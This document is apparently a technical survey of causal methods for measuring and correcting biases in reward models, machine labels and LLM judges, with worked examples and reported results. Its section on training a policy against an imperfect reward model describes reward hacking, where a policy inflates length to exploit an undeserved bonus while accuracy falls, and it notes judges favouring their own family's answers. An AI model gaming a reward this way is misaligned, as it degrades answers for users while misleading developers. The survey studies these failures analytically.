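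They compared three reward models in this way. Simple comparisons of long and short answers overstated how strongly a model called FsfairX rewards length. Developers at the company NCSOFT had built another model to correct several of FsfairX's biases, and it no longer rewarded length but penalised complexity. ArmoRM had neither problem. Simple comparisons also gave larger effects than RATE for complexity and helpfulness but smaller ones for sentiment, so confounding can hide an effect as well as exaggerate it.

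Reber and colleagues also ran a version of their film-review test in which they increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The simple estimate of the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores again rose with the correlation. The estimate from single rewrites varied less, and the one from double rewrites varied least. This shows that rewriting removes the confounding the researchers introduced, but not that the estimate is correct, because a side effect that depends on the direction of the rewrite would bias every estimate in the series by a similar amount.

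### Using the representation of the model that wrote the text

Imai and Nakamura also use a language model to produce texts, but they still adjust for the texts' other features. They warn that generating texts doesn't remove confounding by itself. A model that has learned from ordinary writing will change related things when asked for a candidate with military experience. Their method has five steps:

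1. Ask an open model, such as Llama 3, to write new texts or to repeat existing ones word for word.
2. Show each text to a randomly chosen reader and record the response.
3. Save the model's internal representation of each text. For the version of Llama 3 they used, this is a list of 4,096 numbers taken at the last word or word fragment.
4. Train a neural network to reduce this list to a summary that predicts readers' responses, with separate predictions for texts that have the feature and texts that lack it.
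5. Estimate propensity scores from the summary, and combine them with the predictions in the augmented estimator.

If the model writes without randomness, its full internal representation determines the text exactly, so it can't omit a confounder that is in the text. Keeping only the numbers for the last word might omit one. The full representation also determines the treatment, so adjusting for it directly would violate overlap, which is why the fourth step matters. Some earlier methods also train their representations to predict the treatment. Imai and Nakamura don't, but their training doesn't penalise a summary that happens to retain the treatment, so analysts still have to check the propensity scores.

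The central assumption, separability, is that the text's other features neither determine the treatment nor change because of it. For example, we have to be able to imagine the same biography with and without military experience, which isn't possible if it mentions a dishonourable discharge.

In simulations with 4,000 generated biographies, the method had little bias when separability held, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When the researchers defined the treatment and a confounder by two topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator", every method they tested did badly, including their own.

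They also reanalysed 5,291 ratings from Fong and Grimmer's biography experiment, in which 7% of the rated biographies mentioned the military. On the 100-point scale, they found:

| Method | Effect of military background | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 representation | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Older language model, outcome predictions only | −4.3 | −4.31 to −4.24 |
| Older language model, with propensity scores | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

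The last two estimates can't both be right, and an effect of 46 points is hard to believe. All the propensity scores used to estimate it were below 0.01 or above 0.99. The first estimate is close to the 4.0 points that Fong and Grimmer found for their military service feature. That is reassuring, but both results come from the same experiment, and nobody knows the true effect.

Tierney and colleagues object that the approach requires the confounding to occupy fewer dimensions of the model's representation than the treatment does, an assumption nobody can test inside a black box. The June 2026 version of Imai and Nakamura's paper doesn't state that condition. It assumes that the confounding features have far fewer dimensions than the text itself, and otherwise relies on separability.

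Part of the objection still applies. Although extreme propensity scores can reveal that other features determine the treatment, moderate scores can't establish that those features would stay the same if somebody changed the treatment. Imai and Nakamura agree that this is hard to verify statistically. They suggest having a person or a language model alter only the treatment in each text, collecting new responses, and checking that the estimate barely changes. The test is sensible but requires the same kind of edit as the humility experiment. A researcher with such edits and readers' responses to them could estimate the effect directly by comparing the versions.

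This method suits developers of reward models because they often have access to the model that wrote the responses. If the responses came from another source, they can have an open model repeat them. However, the method requires texts to be randomly assigned to readers, and the assignment isn't random when raters write their own prompts. The method also estimates the effect of only one feature, which researchers must already have chosen and measured.

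### Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers can also use responses rewritten to measure a bias as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither response had a suspected bias, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response, then trained reward models to keep preferring the chosen one. On their controlled pairs, this reduced the models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

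Results varied widely around the average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 3.8 for sycophancy and 4.7 for list formatting. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the original models favoured lists about as much as people did and sycophancy less than people did.

The labels make overcorrection likely because only the rejected response in each added pair has the feature. In a Bradley-Terry model with one weight per feature, each of these pairs pushes the weight down, even if it is already zero or negative. The final weight therefore depends on how many pairs the developer adds as well as on what raters think of the feature. People seem to like lists for their own sake, so the added pairs wrongly train the reward model against them. With flattery, a developer may want the reward model to be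 stricter than the raters, so more disagreement with them isn't necessarily a failure.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use labels that push towards indifference instead. Their method, Crome, starts by asking a language model which qualities make a good answer to a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then makes a good answer worse in one of these respects, or a poor answer better, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels them as ties, because neither answer is any use there. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

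−½ × [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.81 when they differ by 1 in either direction, so training moves the scores closer together whichever answer scores higher.

The researchers compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions. These are the accuracies on RewardBench of models based on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly:

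| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome also did better on 21 of 23 transformations in reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's judgement stays the same after changes such as paraphrasing or irrelevant additions. When the researchers trained Bradley-Terry models instead, Crome scored 2 points higher than RRM overall but 3.3 points lower on the hard chat questions.

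Crome's advantage over RRM also depends on the language model that writes the new answers. On RewardBench, Crome won by 5.3 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash but by only 2.6 with the open model Gemma-3-27B. Srivastava and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the method's strength lies in its causal design, but the halved gain suggests that the quality of the rewriting matters too.

Crome needs no list of biases, because the tied pairs can differ in any way. But the ties rely on an assumption much like RATE's. They teach a reward model that a long irrelevant answer is no better than a short irrelevant one, which removes a bonus for length among relevant answers only if the model treats length the same way in relevant and irrelevant answers. The language model also still has to list the good features. If it omits a quality that people value, such as humour, Crome creates no pairs to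 teach it.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactuals to decide how much to trust each existing preference pair. Simple rules strip surface features such as formatting, verbosity and stock phrases from the chosen response. The method then measures how far its lead over the rejected response changes, and gives the pair a weight of

the larger of 0.1 and 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the preference reverses. If removing the headings cuts a lead of 0.8 to 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.5. The method recalculates these weights throughout training. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the reward model did worse than with no weighting at all.

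On the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance. Reweighting can reduce the influence of misleading pairs, but it can't supply comparisons that are missing from the data. It also reduces the weight of pairs in which raters chose a response partly because they liked its formatting.

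*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a method that intervenes on the reward model and leaves the texts and training data unchanged. It finds neurons whose activity correlates with features on a predefined list of biases, then holds those neurons at a fixed value when the model scores a response. This gives a controlled direct effect like the one Gui and Veitch defined for texts, except that it holds part of the reward model fixed instead of part of the text. Because the method chooses neurons by correlation, it can discard information about quality, as can removing the correlation between reward and length.

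Most of these methods can correct only what someone has specified in advance, whether that is five biases, a set of editing rules or the qualities of a good answer. *RewardExplainer* partly removes this limitation by searching for candidate biases itself. Its counterfactual tests can confirm, for example, that a reward model responds to lists, but the developer still has to decide whether it should. That decision requires evidence about people's preferences, which the reward model's scores can't provide.

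## When a classifier or language model supplies the labels

Evidence about people's preferences is expensive, so researchers and developers often use machine labels instead. A classifier may label emails as courteous or not, or a language model may choose the better of two answers. Some of these labels will be wrong, and how much the errors distort an estimated effect depends on both how many there are and which texts they affect.

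### Random and systematic errors

Suppose half of a charity's emails are courteous. Readers donate 30% of the time after a courteous email and 10% of the time after a blunt one, and nothing else differs between the two kinds, so the true effect of courtesy is 20 percentage points. A classifier labels the emails and gets a random 10% of each kind wrong. Among the emails it labels courteous, 90% really are, so their readers donate 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28% of the time. Readers of the emails it labels blunt donate 12% of the time. The expected estimate is therefore 16 percentage points, and sending more emails doesn't correct the error.

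The same classifier biases the estimate more when courtesy is rare. If only 10% of emails were courteous, it would correctly label 9% of all emails as courteous and wrongly label another 9% as courteous. The estimate would then be about 0.10, half the true effect, although the classifier is still 90% accurate.

Random errors like these shrink an effect. Errors that depend on another feature can create one. Suppose courtesy makes no difference, but readers donate 30% of the time after a long email and 10% after a short one. The charity sends 250 emails of each combination of length and tone. The classifier mistakes 50 of the long blunt emails for courteous ones, and 50 of the short courteous emails for blunt ones:

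| | Labelled courteous | Labelled blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Long emails | 300 | 200 |
| Short emails | 200 | 300 |
| Donation rate | 22% | 18% |

The classifier is again 90% accurate, but courtesy now seems to raise donations by 4 points. If the classifier made the opposite mistakes, courtesy would seem to lower donations by 4 points.

### Intention, perception and proxy

Pryzant and colleagues address this problem in the theory behind TextCause, the estimator described earlier. They distinguish between the politeness a writer intends, the politeness a reader perceives, and a proxy label from a classifier or word list. Advice to writers concerns their intentions, readers respond to what they perceive, and the analyst usually has only the proxy.

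Pryzant and colleagues assume that intention and perception agree, and that the analyst compares texts whose other relevant content is the same. They then prove that

proxy effect = true effect − average of [effect × (ε₀ + ε₁)]

Here ε₀ is the probability that a text labelled polite is impolite, and ε₁ is the probability that a text labelled impolite is polite. In the first courtesy example both are 0.1, so the proxy effect is 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.16.

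Comparing texts with the same content also removes the false effect in the table. Readers of long emails donate 30% of the time whichever label the email has, and readers of short emails donate 10% of the time. Pryzant and colleagues show that the bias can be arbitrarily large without this adjustment.

Even with the adjustment, the estimate is sure to have the right sign only if the classifier beats chance on every kind of text and the feature always helps or always hurts. Suppose courtesy raises donations by 10 points in formal emails and lowers them by 5 in casual ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Suppose also that ε₀ + ε₁ is 0.8 for formal emails and 0.1 for casual ones. The true average effect is +2.5 points, but the estimate is (10 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.9) / 2 = −1.25 points.

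Preference data also contains the three versions of a feature. A developer can instruct a model to write cautiously, a rater may not notice the caution, and a language model may later tag the answer as cautious. If the tags are noisy, an analysis that uses them will probably understate how much raters care about caution.

### Correcting for known error rates

An analyst who knows the error rates can try to correct for the mistakes. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze do this in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (2018) by applying the earlier formula for correcting mistaken thumbs-up ratings separately to each combination of confounder and outcome.

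When the classifier is weak, small mistakes in estimating its error rates can change the corrected result a lot. Suppose the classifier flags 45% of texts and both error rates are 40%. The true share is then (45 − 40)/(100 − 40 − 40), or 25%. An analyst who estimated both rates at 38% would get 29%, and one who estimated them at 42% would get 19%. Wood-Doughty and colleagues found that corrected estimates varied greatly in tests on artificial text and Yelp reviews. On the artificial text, where the classifier was almost perfect, ignoring its errors worked better than correcting for them.

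They had more success when they treated the problem as one of missing data, with the true label recorded for some texts and predicted for the rest. This requires that, given everything the analyst observes, whether a label is missing does not depend on its true value. Analysts can guarantee this by choosing at random which texts an expert labels.

### Adding a random sample of expert labels

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, build a method on such a sample, which they call design-based supervised learning (DSL). It replaces each document's outcome with

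Ỹ = Ŷ + (R/π) × (Y − Ŷ)

Ŷ is the prediction based on the machine's label, Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability that an expert labels it. The formula has the same structure as the augmented estimator, which also corrects predictions with weighted errors. The analyst then uses Ỹ as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

Suppose a machine labels 10,000 comments and marks 30% of them as angry. Experts label a random 500, so π is 0.05. In that sample the machine marks 31% as angry and the experts mark 25%, so the machine overcounts by 6 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%. If the machine wrongly marked one of the sampled comments as angry, Ỹ for that comment is 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. The −19 cancels 19 similar mistakes in comments that no expert read.

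The machine's labels improve precision because the experts only have to measure its errors. If it wrongly marks 8% of all comments as angry and misses another 2% that are angry, the standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the 500 expert labels alone.

The machine's labels can be biased in any way, provided that these conditions hold:

- The analyst knows π for every document, and it is never zero.
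- The expert labels are correct.
- All the documents are available when the analyst draws the sample.
- The machine labels the outcome. The method doesn't cover a machine-labelled treatment, such as the courtesy of an email.

Egami and colleagues also train the model that produces Ŷ by cross-fitting, so that a document's own expert label never influences its prediction. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in the same year, uses the same idea. When the expert-labelled documents are a simple random sample, it estimates an average by adding the mean difference between expert and machine labels to the average machine label, as in the example.

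In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated the share of 500 real texts that contained misinformation. The machine's labels were 78% accurate, but the estimate based on them alone was 9 percentage points off. DSL, which combined the machine's labels with 100 expert labels, had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. For toxicity, where the machine was only 57% accurate, its labels barely reduced the error, from 5.0 points to 4.9.

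### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a researcher would reach a different conclusion by using machine labels. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels:

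| Labels from | Finds an effect when human labels show none | Misses an effect | Reverses an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Conclusions drawn from the smallest models' labels were wrong about 50% of the time, compared with 31% for the best, averaged over hypotheses with and without an effect. Using larger models reduced the number of missed effects but not the number of false ones. Labels from all three language models in the table also produced false effects about three times as often as random labels did, which suggests that the models' errors are systematic.

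These rates depend partly on the definition of a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues count an effect as absent if the p-value from the human labels is above 0.05, so some of the "false" effects may be real ones that fell just short of significance with those labels. Reversals are harder to explain this way. High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions either. In one task, a model with an accuracy score (F1) of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time.

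Researchers can also exploit this freedom deliberately. By choosing among the seven best models and a few prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 70% of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile.

The problem persists with newer models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested recent ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. In one test, they asked whether Republican legislators' tweets were more uncivil than Democrats'. The Republican coefficient was negative with human labels but positive with labels from each of ten combinations of language model and prompt, and significantly so in eight.

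Taking a vote among models wouldn't reliably fix this, because they make many of the same mistakes. When at least one of two language models mislabelled a tweet, both did 52% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 13%.

DSL brought the estimates back to the human benchmark, but they were imprecise. With human labels for 10% of the tweets, the 95% interval was 0.25 wide using those labels alone, 0.30 when the best language model's labels were added, and 0.46 with the worst's. The worst model mislabelled 48% of the tweets, and correcting that many errors added more noise than its labels removed. Combining three models brought the width back to about that of the human labels alone, so even then the machine labels added little. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) states that expert labels for 5–10% of the texts are enough to remove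 bias and improve precision, but here labels for 10% removed the bias without improving precision.

Across their tasks, Baumann and colleagues similarly found that corrections such as DSL reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

### Language models as raters

In preference learning, a model often replaces the human rater. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this as a cheaper way to compare chatbots, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers now also use these judgments to train reward models and filter training data. DSL only covers machine labels for outcomes, but that restriction isn't an obstacle here because the choice between two answers is an outcome.

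If a judge's errors are random, a reward model trained on its choices still ranks answers correctly, given enough data. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the judge reports a person's preference but flips it 40% of the time. The judge will choose A in 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54% of comparisons. The difference in Bradley-Terry reward between A and B shrinks from 0.85 to 0.16, but A still has the higher reward.

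Position bias is systematic, but a developer can make it behave like random error by randomizing the order of the answers. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons a judge picks whichever answer comes first, and in the rest it picks answer A 70% of the time. A wins 76% of comparisons if it always comes first and 56% if it always comes second. If the order is random, A wins 66%, so the bias only shrinks A's lead.

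Swapping the positions of two answers doesn't remove a judge's preference for length, because an answer is equally long in either position. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to add log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the longer answer's score. Collecting more judgments would make the estimate of that bonus more precise but wouldn't remove it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that verbosity bias varies between model families, so a correction designed for one provider's judge may not work for another's.

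Judges may also favour answers written by themselves or by models in their own family. This is hard to measure because those answers may be better, so a high win rate could be a document effect of quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that separate favouritism from quality by using tasks with checkable answers. It also tests whether familiarity explains the preference, by recording the probability the judge assigns to each answer. An experimenter can also change only the name attached to an answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels alone bias judges in both directions.

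Agreement rates don't distinguish these errors from random ones. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a small and a larger Qwen3 model agreed on 62% of pairs of chatbot replies, and the larger one agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 78% of pairs of summaries. The disagreements could be random, or one model could be choosing the longer answer every time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures 12 types of bias only on comparisons that the judge originally got right, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as bias.

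### Correcting a win rate and correcting a reward model

A developer who only wants to know how often model A beats model B can correct the judge's average with a small sample of human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the human labels alone, depending on the judge's error rates and the true win rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups of answers.

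Xia and colleagues extend the idea to training. A training loss is also an average, so they correct it in the same way:

corrected loss = judge's loss − average of w × [ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label)]

Here ℓ is the loss on one pair. The judge's loss is averaged over all the pairs it labelled, and the second average includes only the pairs that people labelled too. The weight w adjusts for any difference between the kinds of responses in the two datasets. Xia and colleagues apply this method to direct preference optimisation, but a reward model's loss has the same form.

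They tested it by training models on judge labels for every pair, with human labels for a random 20%. The figures below are win rates against reference answers, at a setting with little randomness in the model's writing:

| Task and source of errors | No correction | Corrected | Correct labels for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels flipped at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
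| Dialogue, 40% of labels flipped at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closes about 90% of the gap when errors are random, but only 60% when they come from a real judge. The last row is the better test, because random flips leave the ranking of answers unchanged and can't reproduce a preference for length. It is still imperfect, because a stronger language model both supplied the "human" labels in that row and judged the results. Xia and colleagues also don't compare this version of their method with training on the human-labelled 20% alone, so the machine labels might have added little, as in the study of uncivil tweets.

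If the human labels come from an older dataset, a few pairs with large weights w could dominate the correction. The weight is the probability of both responses under the model that wrote the judge's pairs, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled pairs. If each word of a 200-word response is just 1% more probable under the first model, the ratio is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, for that response and about 53.5 for two such responses. Developers can avoid this instance of the overlap problem by having people label a random sample of the pairs that the judge labelled, which makes every weight 1.

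Even with perfect weights, correcting a reward model is harder than correcting a win rate. With a sample of 500 human choices, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points. If 2% of the pairs are about medicine, the sample includes only ten of them, and the standard error for those is about 16 points. A judge could also overrate long answers to medical questions and underrate long answers to legal ones by the same amount. The win rate would then need no correction, but a reward model trained on the judge's choices would be wrong on both subjects.

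A flexible model can also overfit to the correction. The correction is zero when the judge and the human agree on a pair. When they disagree, it is −w × d, where d is the model's score for the answer the human chose minus its score for the other answer. Raising d from 5 to 10 barely lowers the ordinary loss, but the corrected loss keeps falling as d grows. A model that can memorise individual pairs could therefore lower the loss without limit by giving extreme scores to the few pairs on which the judge and the human disagreed. Xia and colleagues exclude this in their theory by assuming that rewards are bounded and that the model has limited complexity.

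Under those assumptions, the error from the human sample is at most proportional to

√(vν/n)

where n is the number of human-labelled pairs, ν is how often the judge and the human disagree, and v measures the model's complexity. If ν is 0.1, this term is as small as it would be with ten times as many human labels and no judge. But ν also includes the ordinary variation between people. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer, and a judge chooses it with exactly that probability. The judge will still disagree with a randomly chosen person 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A complex model with a large v needs more human labels, whereas for a single average there is no such term.

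The human labels can also be biased. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that human judgments are often noisy and that LLM judges trained on them inherit their biases. If raters prefer padded responses, a correction based on their choices will preserve that preference, because it only fits the reward model to those choices.

Egami and colleagues say their method is not meant for labelling individual documents or for drawing conclusions about documents that weren't available for sampling. A reward model has to do both. It scores single responses, and during training the policy generates new ones that no person has labelled. Training then reinforces the responses with the highest scores, so errors that would cancel in an average no longer cancel. If 64 equally good answers have random scoring errors that average zero, the error of the top-scoring answer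 will average more than two standard deviations above zero.

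## What changes when a policy is trained on the estimate

A political scientist who estimates the effect of humble wording can stop at the estimate, but a developer then trains a policy to write whatever the reward model scores highly, which changes the texts being scored. Training makes overrated features more common, along with those that are rightly scored highly, and it can combine features in ways that were rare in the preference data. The reward model's scores for those combinations are extrapolations that can't be checked against the original data.

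### How a small error grows

Suppose a rater cares only about correctness, but a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer plus 0.1 for every 100 words. The starting policy's answers average 300 words and are right 80% of the time. When only one of two answers is correct, the reward model ranks it higher unless the wrong one is at least 1,000 words longer. That almost never happens, so a test on existing answers would find practically no mistakes.

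Now suppose training can change the length, and every extra 100 words lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points because there is more room for errors. Each 100 words then gains 0.1 for length and loses only 0.02 for correctness, so the policy keeps writing more:

| Average length | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 80% | 1.1 |
| 1,300 words | 60% | 1.9 |
| 2,300 words | 40% | 2.7 |

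The usual safeguard is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose strength is β. If the starting lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words, the best policy under the penalty has an average length of

300 + 100 × 0.08/β words

With β at 0.08, answers grow by 100 words and accuracy falls to 78%. With β at 0.004, they grow by 2,000 words and accuracy falls to 40%. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the policy moves in the wrong direction at every β. Removing the undeserved 0.1 would reverse the direction, but unlike the penalty, this requires the developer to know that length is the problem.

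*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds on a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large reward model stood in for human judgement and smaller ones learned from its choices. As a policy trained on a smaller model's scores moved away from its starting point, the large model's score first rose with the square root of the divergence and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation degrades in a similar way, although it trains no separate reward model.

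### Carrying an estimate to new texts

Statisticians have a standard way to predict responses to texts that differ from the ones people rated. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, apply it to language. They start with a source collection that readers rated in a randomised experiment, and they want the average response to a target collection. If P_R(x) and P_T(x) are the probabilities of text x in the source and the target, the estimate is

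the average of w(X)·Y, with w(X) = P_T(X)/P_R(X)

A text that is five times as common in the target collection as in the source collection gets five times the weight. This is inverse propensity weighting again, so the two collections must overlap. Lin and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to transport an effect from technical manuals to Shakespearean poetry.

Long before overlap fails completely, the weights become too uneven to use. The effective number of ratings is roughly the actual number divided by the average squared weight. In the length example, if the average moves by δ standard deviations, the average squared weight is e^(δ²). With 10,000 ratings of answers that average 300 words:

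| Average length of the new answers | Divergence from the start | Average squared weight | Effective ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 400 words | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 500 words | 2 | 55 | 183 |
| 600 words | 4.5 | 8,103 | 1 |

At 600 words, the estimate depends almost entirely on a few of the longest answers in the data. The divergence grows with the square of the shift, and the variance grows exponentially with the divergence. A penalty on divergence therefore also keeps the weights manageable, so a developer who uses this kind of correction needs the penalty too.

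In practice nobody knows the weights exactly. Lin and colleagues estimate them in two ways. One trains a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The other asks GPT-3 how probable each text is under two different instructions, such as writing a positive statement and writing a negative one. They divide the weights by their average to make them more stable. They tested both methods on collections where they could also measure the target response directly, and compared them with a model that learned to predict responses on the source and then labelled the target texts. These are the typical errors, in standard deviations of the target response:

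| Method | Amazon reviews | Emotional sentences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted responses | 0.073 | 0.903 | 0.351 |
| Weights from a classifier | 0.019 | 0.832 | 0.257 |
| Weights from GPT-3 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.943 |

The classifier did better than prediction every time, although it had an unfair advantage on the Amazon reviews, where the researchers used the true probabilities. The GPT-3 weights were the best on one dataset and the worst on another. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the tiny probability of any particular text, because dividing one tiny number by another magnifies small differences between them.

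The transported effects are document effects, which can change between collections even if readers respond to each feature in the same way. Mentions of family had no significant effect on whether readers saw a Reddit comment as hateful, but when the effect was transported to Gab, another social network, the estimate was that they made comments seem less hateful.

The distribution of Gab texts was fixed, but a policy's output changes during training, so the developer has to recompute the weights after every update. The updates also push the policy towards texts with few ratings.

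### Training on weighted outcomes

The same three researchers put the weights inside the training objective. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, define the value of a language model f as the average response if random readers received random texts from it. Their data are ratings of single texts, not choices between pairs. Causal preference optimisation (CPO) looks for the model that maximises

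the average of w(X)·Y, with w(X) = P_f(X)/P_R(X)

where P_f(x) is the probability that f writes text x. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a model g that predicts the response to a text:

the average of w(X)·(Y − g(X)) over the rated texts + the average of g over texts from f

Like the augmented estimator, this is unbiased if either P_R or g is correct, so g can learn from a large confounded dataset as long as a smaller randomised one corrects its errors. It also has lower variance than CPO if g predicts well and the developer generates many more texts than people rated. To avoid generating new texts after every update, Lin and colleagues sample texts once from a fixed model and reweight them, which adds a second set of weights.

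The guarantee applies to a model chosen before looking at the data, but training uses the data to choose the model with the highest estimate. Suppose a sample of 100 rated texts includes one that had a probability of 0.01 on each draw and was rated 60 out of 100, and another that had a probability of 0.001 and was rated 50. For a policy that always writes the first text, the estimate is 60/0.01/100 = 60. For one that always writes the second, it is 50/0.001/100 = 500, which is above the maximum rating of 100. The estimator is still unbiased, because the second text would appear in only about one sample in ten and the estimate would be zero in the others. But the developer has only one sample, and maximising the estimate on it favours the text that readers liked less. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of texts would reduce the 500 to 50.

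Lin and colleagues consider the overlap assumption unlikely to cause trouble in practice. Taken literally, though, it fails when an experiment draws texts from a fixed list, because any sentence not on the list has a probability of zero and a language model routinely writes such sentences. The researchers avoid this by estimating P_R with a language model trained on the rated texts, since the model gives every sentence some probability. P_R is then also an estimate, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

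They trained Llama 2 7B on comments that people had marked as hateful or not, and on texts from Fong and Grimmer's Hong Kong experiment. GPT-4 then compared the outputs on 2,000 prompts per dataset. One baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the texts, and the other maximised g alone, much as a developer maximises a reward model. The win rates have a margin of error of about 2 points:

| Comparison | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
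|---|---|---|
| CPO against fine-tuning | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| CPO against g alone | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| DR-CPO against fine-tuning | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| DR-CPO against g alone | 56.0% | 48.2% |

These gains are small, and on the Hong Kong texts DR-CPO did slightly worse than fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues suggest that g added noise there because responses to those texts were hard to predict. The judge is also a weak measure of persuasion. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, people agreed with each other at 0.17 and with GPT-4 at 0.22.

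A further test reversed every rating that g learned from. This hurt the policy that relied on g alone, which lost 54.6% of comparisons with its unconfounded counterpart. DR-CPO should have been unaffected, but it won 54.4% of its comparisons. A predictor trained on reversed ratings has no obvious reason to help, so chance or a poor g may explain the result better than double robustness does.

Neither baseline included the simplest safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the causal correction is better than that penalty or adds anything to it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend double robustness to preference pairs. Their method is consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct, and they report better results than existing algorithms.

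### Adjusting preference pairs for their context

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does compare a causal correction with methods that already have the penalty. Its method, CDPO, adds an adjustment for a recorded confounder, u, to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which limits how far a policy moves from its starting model. In HH-RLHF, u is whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. In SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, u is which of 18 communities the question came from.

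The correction uses the backdoor adjustment, a standard formula for removing confounding:

P(L | do(x, y, y′)) = the sum over u of P(L | x, y, y′, u) × P(u)

As before, L is the rater's choice and "do" means somebody sets the texts. In the earlier example of experts and beginners, 68% of the people who ask niche questions choose the technical answer. Each group makes up half of all raters, so the formula weights them equally, which lowers the share to 50%.

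Every confounder has to be in u. If a dataset records the community but not the voter's expertise, adjustment can remove only the confounding that comes from the community. Overlap must hold too, because the formula can't make up for combinations of rater and prompt that are missing from the data.

The published algorithm also departs from the formula. It inserts a value of u into the prompt, computes the usual DPO loss, and averages the loss over several values, but it draws those values at random instead of using the pair's own value. If we labelled each niche question "expert" or "beginner" at random, the technical answer would win 68% of the pairs under both labels. The average would still be 68%, so the confounding would remain.

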